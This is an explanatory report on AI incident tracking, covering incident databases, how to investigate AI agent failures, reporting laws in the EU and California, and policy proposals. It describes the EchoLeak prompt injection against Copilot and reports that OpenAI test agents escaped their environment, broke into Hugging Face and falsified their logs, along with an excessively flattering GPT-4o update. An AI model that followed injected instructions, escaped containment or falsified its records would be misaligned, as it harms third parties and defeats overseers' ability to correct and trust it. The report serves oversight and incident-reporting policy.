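The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated system. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system takes its data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to other OECD material, software then sorts the events by features such as country, sector and severity.

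The OECD calls actual harm an "incident" and potential harm a "hazard", according to The Living Library's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The AIID, by contrast, counts near harms as incidents and classes harms that have not yet occurred or been detected as "issues".

The third major collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Like the AIID, it accepts submissions from the public, and editors review them.

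| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | News and trade media, plus some official documents | International news outlets | News and trade media |
| Who selects events | Editors | Mostly software | Editors |
| What it covers | Alleged harm and near harm, with "issues" kept separate | Actual harm ("incidents") and potential harm ("hazards") | Harm and tangible risk of harm, including controversies |

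These differences have a large effect on the totals. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gave the AIID's total since its start as 1,140 incidents, at a time when the OECD monitor was adding about 330 a month. At that rate, the monitor would add as many incidents in about three and a half months. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the conflicting definitions make comparable research difficult.

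### Linking new reports automatically

Human editors take time to check whether a new report describes a known incident. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that could help. It converts each report and incident record into an embedding, then ranks the known incidents by similarity to the report.

The researchers used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AIID. They trained the models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 items. The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, or 77.2% when given only the titles. A conventional word-matching search scored 58.4%.

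In another experiment, they added the training reports in date order. The model's top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with the oldest fifth of the training data to 95.3% with all of it, although it fell to 88.3% along the way. The test reports stayed the same, so the experiment shows the value of more training data but not how well the model would handle later events.

A larger limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The 3,805 reports covered 815 incidents, so about one report in five must have been the first about its incident. The software would still have ranked old incidents as possible matches for those reports, and a new accident that resembled an earlier one could easily look like a duplicate. An editor could use the ranking to search faster but would still have to decide whether the event was new.

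### Why the counts are not failure rates

The AIID had 815 incident records in October 2024 and 962 in March 2025. By July 27, 2026 it had 1,597 (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*), almost double the total 21 months earlier. The record numbers run higher (the front page had reached 1697 by September 21), but they don't show the total because editors retire a number when they merge two records.

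Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, an increase of 55%. Another count from the same database gives 346 for 2025. Neither figure shows whether AI systems became more likely to fail, because

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures recorded

Nobody knows the total exposure of all AI systems or the share of their failures that reach the database. The table below shows how three sets of invented assumptions would each explain the same 55% increase.

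| Change in use | Change in the share of failures recorded | Implied change in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% more | None | 22% lower |
| 20% more | 30% higher | None |
| 20% more | 30% lower | 85% higher |

The share of incidents that databases record depends partly on what journalists choose to cover. Atherton and McGregor expect databases to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent failures inside private organisations. The mix of subjects covered also changes over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some take a declining share, and others are covered intermittently.

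The count also depends on a small number of people. Richards and colleagues found that a few contributors had each submitted hundreds of reports to the AIID, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former editors. If one of them took a long holiday or spent a month searching court records, the count could change even if the number of failures did not.

The database also keeps adding incidents from past years. In September 2026 its newest entries included a Kansas police lieutenant's arrest in 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich in 2024, which the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. Counts of 2025 incidents made on different dates can therefore differ, which may explain the gap between 346 and 362. A comparison of two years made on the same day is also biased, because the more recent year has had less time for late additions.

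Changes in how a database collects incidents can also look like trends. According to the AI Incident Database, its early records came partly from the top three pages of Google results. Its editors have since added to the rules for accepting reports. OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that the OECD monitor detected incidents differently before November 2024. A jump in recorded incidents around that date would therefore be hard to interpret.

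Incident counts can be misleading, as driverless taxis show. Chincholikar and Chawla's sample, which covers events from 2019 to July 2026, links 17 incidents to Waymo and 12 to Cruise. These counts can't be used to compare the companies' safety, because Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023, while Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo's published figures imply about 185 injury crashes over those miles. Even if each of the 17 records described a different injury crash, the sample would include less than a tenth of them. For most other AI systems, nobody publishes a fuller list that would show how much the database has missed.

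### What companies tell their investors

Company filings may contain information that incident databases lack. Chincholikar and Chawla examined how often incidents in the AIID also appear in the reports that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The researchers started with the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They could not match most of these to a US-listed company, because the record named a private firm, an individual or an organisation they could not identify with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

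| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 7 of the 307 incidents (2.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.6%) were identifiable from the event itself or from its legal consequences. Even the general language was often only loosely related, matching either the technology or the harm but not both in 194 of the 278 cases.

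General Motors, Meta, Tesla and Zillow made all seven disclosures. Alphabet had the most incidents in the sample, 86, and disclosed none of them in these filings. The disclosed events tended to involve large costs or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in the filings.

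Companies were not clearly more likely to disclose severe incidents. They disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a threefold difference between these groups, so its result is weak evidence about whether severity affects disclosure.

The search may have missed some disclosures. The researchers checked by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure, and found nothing they had overlooked. They calculate an upper bound of 7.2% on the share missed. But only 20 of the 40 came from the 278 incidents with general language, and the rest came from the small group with no related language. Finding no missed disclosures in 20 incidents gives an upper bound of 14% for the general-language group, or about 39 incidents. The classification of legal consequences was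 also unreliable, since a second reviewer disagreed with all three cases. The total is between five and seven, depending on how these are resolved.

US securities rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and no general rule required them to report AI incidents during the study period, so these results are not evidence that companies broke the law. A wrongful denial of a service could be serious for one customer without affecting a large company's accounts. The companies may also have discussed some incidents on their websites or in calls with investors, which the study did not cover.

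The study shows that filings cannot fill the gaps in the AIID, because they identify very few incidents, mostly ones with legal or financial consequences. It also started from events already in the AIID, so it could not find incidents missing from both sources. For the same reason, the overlap cannot be used for a capture–recapture estimate, which would require an independent search of the filings.

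### Finding a signal without knowing exposure

The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in which a medical device may have played a part. Manufacturers and hospitals must file certain reports, and doctors and patients can file voluntarily. The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate or compare failure rates, because the reports are incomplete and do not include how often people used each device.

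Misses by a learned system are especially likely to go unreported. When a sepsis alert fails to warn about a patient, the software shows no visible fault, and staff may not realise it should have warned them. If someone does file a report, investigators still need the software version, the input, the output and the confirmed diagnosis to work out what went wrong.

Drug-safety analysts have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects. They often use the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares the kinds of complaint that different products receive:

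PRR = (share of the product's reports that mention the problem) ÷ (share of other products' reports that mention it)

Suppose a database has 200 reports about one AI device for reading scans, and 20 of them mention a missed detection. It has 5,000 reports about other such devices, and 100 mention one. Then

PRR = (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 5,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

We would expect 4 missed detections among this device's reports, instead of 20, if they were as common as among the other devices' reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 3.2 to 7.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

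The ratio can be 5 whether the device has more or fewer reported misses per use than the other devices, so it does not mean that the device is five times as likely to miss something. Suppose hospitals used the other devices 10 million times, which gives 10 reported misses per million uses. The same reports would give this device 20 per million, or twice as many, if hospitals used it 1 million times, but 5 per million, or half as many, if they used it 4 million times.

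A change in the number of unrelated complaints can also alter the ratio. If an earlier fix for a freezing screen had prevented 100 of the 200 reports, the 20 missed detections would make up 20% of the remaining reports. The ratio would rise to 10, although the device missed no more tumours than before. Publicity can raise the ratio too, because a news story about one missed tumour may encourage other hospitals to report theirs.

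A dangerous product can also have an unremarkable ratio. If every type of failure were ten times as likely in one device as in its rivals, and people reported each type at the usual rate, missed detections would make up the same share of the device's reports as of its rivals' reports, so the ratio would be 1.

An analyst who finds a ratio of 5 should therefore start by reading the 20 reports. If 15 of them describe the same event, only six separate events remain among 186. Assuming that the other products' reports contain no duplicates, the ratio falls to 1.6, which chance could explain. If the 20 events are separate, the analyst has good reason to ask the manufacturer how often hospitals used the device and to test it on similar scans. Those steps can produce a failure rate.

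### What the databases can show

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. A hospital considering medical scribe software can learn from Incident 1695 that such software may add drug use to a patient's record, even without knowing the worldwide failure rate.

The hospital can then turn the incident into a test by running the scribe on recorded consultations in which nobody mentions drugs and counting how often the software adds them. If it found no errors in 3,000 independent recordings, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000, provided the recordings resemble its own consultations.

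Databases can also show that the same problem has occurred in different places. In September 2026 the AIID's front page had separate records of police officers in Kansas and California who had used the same company's licence-plate readers to track women they knew. A police department that read only local news might have treated its own case as one officer's misconduct. Two cases do not show how common the abuse is, but they give other departments a reason to check their search logs.

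Recurrence is most informative after a correction. If a similar event happens with the corrected software, the correction did not prevent every failure of that kind. An absence of new records, such as Waymo's lack of citations since March, is much weaker evidence that a correction worked.

Little evidence shows that developers use the databases in these ways. Richards and colleagues describe studies that used AIID incidents to classify software bugs, failures in monitoring deployed models and security threats. They consider the lessons narrow because only a few incidents include enough technical information. Using the database in an undergraduate machine learning course was also found to improve students' understanding of AI harms and their sense of urgency about them. These examples involve researchers and teachers, but the database's intended users include product managers, risk officers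 and engineers.

Developers also contribute little information. In 2023, the AIID's editors began tagging public responses from the companies involved, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one. A response can simply acknowledge that the event happened, so companies explained the cause even less often.

Richards and colleagues contrast this with the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in that case, including organisational and cultural ones. He could do so because official investigators had published detailed findings, which most incidents in the database lack.

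## Reporting, investigating and correcting a failure

After the pedestrian crash that Macrae studied, official investigators could examine the car's records and question the people who ran the tests. A chatbot or clinical alert also leaves records when it fails, but usually only the developer or operator can see them, and either may delete them within weeks.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a hospital uses an *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, to manage appointments, and the agent cancels a patient's urgent scan. The booking system shows the cancellation but not the reason. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that investigators need in such cases. For the cancelled scan, it would include:

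- *Inputs:* the patient's message, the developer's standing instructions and anything else the agent read.
- *Outputs:* the agent's answers and its reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a task before acting.
- *Exact version:* the model, the surrounding software and their settings on that day, with a log of recent changes.
- *Tool actions:* each request the agent sent to the booking system, and each reply.
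- *Surrounding conditions:* for example, whether the booking system was slow and who had allowed the agent to cancel scans.

If the booking system wrongly replied that the scan was unconfirmed, the agent may have followed its instructions correctly. An investigator who never saw that reply might blame the model, and the developer might retrain it without fixing the booking system.

The reasoning trace is a useful clue but not proof, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. A better check is to run the case again on the same version. This can take many attempts, because an agent may act differently each time. If the agent makes the mistake in 2% of runs, an investigator has a 67% chance of missing it in 20 runs and needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

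The investigator can then change one condition at a time. If the agent cancels the scan in 20 of 1,000 runs with a slow booking system and in none of 1,000 with a normal one, the delay almost certainly contributed.

Logs may be deleted before a failure can be reported or investigated. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and had agreements with some customers to keep nothing. Suppose the agent cancels the scan on March 1 and the hospital notices on April 10. A developer that had to file a report within 15 days of discovery would have until April 25, but under a 30-day policy it would have deleted the logs on March 31. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

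### Three categories of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to trace the chain of causes leading to an accident. The last column applies their categories to the cancelled scan.

| Category | What it covers | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The instructions tell the agent to free unconfirmed slots |
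| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The booking system times out and returns an empty record |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | The agent treats the empty record as an unconfirmed booking |

"Cognitive" describes visible flaws in the agent's behavior, and the researchers do not assume that it thinks like a person. All three causes in the table could be present at once, but it is useful to separate them because different people can correct them. For instance, the hospital can repair the booking system and the developer can change the instructions.

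One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

Ezell and colleagues could identify causes in each category from public information. The software around the model did not filter out the malicious instructions or the harmful output. The attacker could put text into an inbox that Copilot read. The model then either failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. These two errors need different corrections, but the public record does not show which one occurred. Investigators would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the history of Copilot's defences, including the fix, to determine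 this and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

Even a system's developers may struggle to identify the cause of a failure. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator may therefore have to test combinations of changes, and an update with four changes has 16 possible combinations.

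The framework is most useful as a checklist. Ezell and colleagues illustrate it with public cases but do not test whether two investigators using it separately would find the same causes.

### How aviation obtains reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

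The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to collect and share such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else involved describes an unsafe event.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the reporter for details.
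3. NASA removes the details that identify the reporter and sends back a receipt as proof of filing.
4. If the hazard still exists, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can correct it. It also publishes many of the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

The receipt matters because it can give the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it will normally not impose a fine or suspend their licence. This applies only if the violation was unintentional, the reporter filed within 10 days, and the FAA had not found another violation by them in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not covered.

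The system has received roughly 100,000 reports in a typical recent year. This volume is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but weak evidence about how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and procedures also improved over the same decades. No one can calculate a failure rate from voluntary reports either, for the same reasons that apply to public incident databases.

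AI lacks several of the conditions that make this system work. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, but an AI agent's near miss may appear only in its logs. The immunity protects an individual's licence, while an AI company worries about lawsuits and its reputation. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report describes. AI also has no body independent of the regulators that, like NASA, receives reports, analyses them and warns the whole industry.

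*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory and voluntary reporting could work together. Aviation uses both, and because the NTSB investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information, the voluntary system can focus on events that would otherwise go unrecorded.

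### What EU and California law require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as AI that screens job applicants, and for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks.

For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

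Infor.pl's *Nie każdy błąd AI można naprawić. Przepisy przewidują poważne incydenty i procedury* explains that the provider must report once a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, even if indirect. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the cause later. Filing a report does not count as an admission of liability.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

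Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers near misses. A company may have to reassess its safety measures after a near miss but does not have to report it, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

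California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
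- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to elicit such deception.

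Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered harm.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider, to national authorities | Provider, to the AI Office | Developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; the public may also report |
| Threshold | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | The same types of harm | The four kinds listed above |
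| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What becomes public | No routine publication | No routine publication | Anonymised, combined information once a year |

California exempts the individual reports from its public records law. The first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the section of the law posted on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

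California also requires only a brief report, which must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. This is enough to alert officials, but they would have to ask separately for the logs, model version and tool actions.

If the hospital restored the cancelled scan before the patient came to any harm, none of these rules would normally require a report.

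### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody died or was physically injured, so the incident is a test of whether the rules cover a serious loss of control with limited harm.

California's AI safety law did not cover the incident, according to a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, who said at a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local). The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

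OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But EU rules do not require routine sharing of the lessons with other developers or an independent investigation, so the notification did not ensure that anyone outside OpenAI would establish the causes.

Outside researchers needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research agreed to study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and corrected the problem.

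Their report still included useful findings, including evidence that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. Investigators therefore need records that an agent cannot alter. But the limits excluded much of what a regulator would want to know, such as whether the company could have stopped the agents sooner.

A company may report an incident even when the law does not clearly require it. In a separate case, OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the takeover met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has not said when the report arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was prompt.

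OpenAI has since called for California to broaden SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend, by November 16, how to extend mandatory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

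### GovAI's recommendations

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable *agent attribution*, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent responsible.
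5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test *safe harbor* arrangements, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan corrections, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons.

The Hugging Face case strongly supports the second and third recommendations, because the agents were in a test when they attacked another company, and the company under investigation set the limits of the outside inquiry. The argument for preserving data is also strong, since investigators cannot recover a deleted log. The proposals on near misses and safe harbors are harder to assess because much depends on their details.

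### Burden, liability and volume

Industry groups object to the burden of reporting. When California passed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that it would make developers spend time and resources on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Agents have since broken into other companies' systems, so that risk is no longer hypothetical. The objection still applies to a vague duty to report near misses. If "could have caused harm" included every dangerous request that a filter blocked, the developer of the invented filter would have to report 990 successful blocks a day.

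A narrower rule might require a report only when every planned safeguard had failed and luck or a last-minute human intervention prevented harm. This would exclude the filter's successes but include the cancelled scan if a nurse happened to notice the cancellation. Using a short initial form and fully investigating only the more serious cases would also reduce the work involved.

Fear of liability can discourage companies from reporting failures or keeping records. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbors for this reason, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The EU's rule that a report is not an admission offers less protection than a safe harbor, because the facts in the report could still help someone bring a claim. In California, the attorney general can receive incident reports and also enforces the law, with penalties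 of up to $1 million.

A broad safe harbor could let a company ignore a known fault and then gain protection by reporting the resulting failure. The aviation system reduces this risk by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI version could similarly restrict how regulators use the report itself but let them act on evidence from other sources. It is unknown whether this would persuade companies to report more, so GovAI's proposal for a pilot is sensible.

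Regulators may also receive more reports than they can read. If near-miss reporting brought in 10,000 reports a year and each took two hours to assess, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time analysts. Those analysts would need to understand AI systems, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack such expertise. California must decide how to prioritise incident information as it implements SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

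Grouping reports by cause would reduce the work. If 2,000 of the 10,000 described the same flaw in one widely used model, an analyst could study a few of them in detail and count the rest. Officials could also read a random sample of the reports they ranked as low priority, to check whether they had missed serious ones. A regulator with a staff of two or three, however, would do better to start with a high threshold and lower it as its capacity grew.

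### Turning a finding into a fix

A developer may need to switch off a faulty system immediately, but changing it too soon can destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. In practice, this means saving a copy of the system and its logs before working on a correction.

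Suppose an investigation finds that the invented filter misses 10% of dangerous requests in a new language, compared with 1% in other languages. The developer can turn this finding into a fix in three steps:

1. *Write a new test.* Testers collect 600 dangerous requests in the language. Developers use 300 to study the fault, and the testers keep the other 300 secret.
2. *Make a change.* The developers add examples in the language to the training data. They then run the secret test, along with all the older tests, because retraining may have weakened the filter elsewhere.
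3. *State a measure that would show recurrence.* Every month, testers write 300 new dangerous requests in the language and send them through the live filter. The developer commits in advance to reopening the investigation if the filter misses eight or more.

If the fix has lowered the miss rate to 1%, the filter will miss about three of the 300 requests in a monthly test, and the chance of eight or more misses is only about 1%. If the rate is still 5%, that chance is about 98%. If eight misses trigger an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly tests is about 13%, which is tolerable if an alarm leads to a review and not an automatic shutdown.

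Before it sees the results, the developer has to state how it will measure whether a correction worked. Otherwise it can cite whichever figure has improved, such as the number of complaints, even if people have only stopped reporting the failures. In Waymo's school-bus recall, the useful measure would have been violations per stopped bus encountered, for each software version.

The monthly test can miss failures because testers may write requests that are easier to recognise than those of real users. Reviewers should therefore keep reading a random sample of the live requests that the filter passes in that language, and add any new kind of miss to the test.

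Other developers' filters may have the same weakness, and those developers could use the 600 requests to test for it without access to the first developer's model or training data. Publishing the requests would also help people who want to get past a filter, so developers would have to share them privately.
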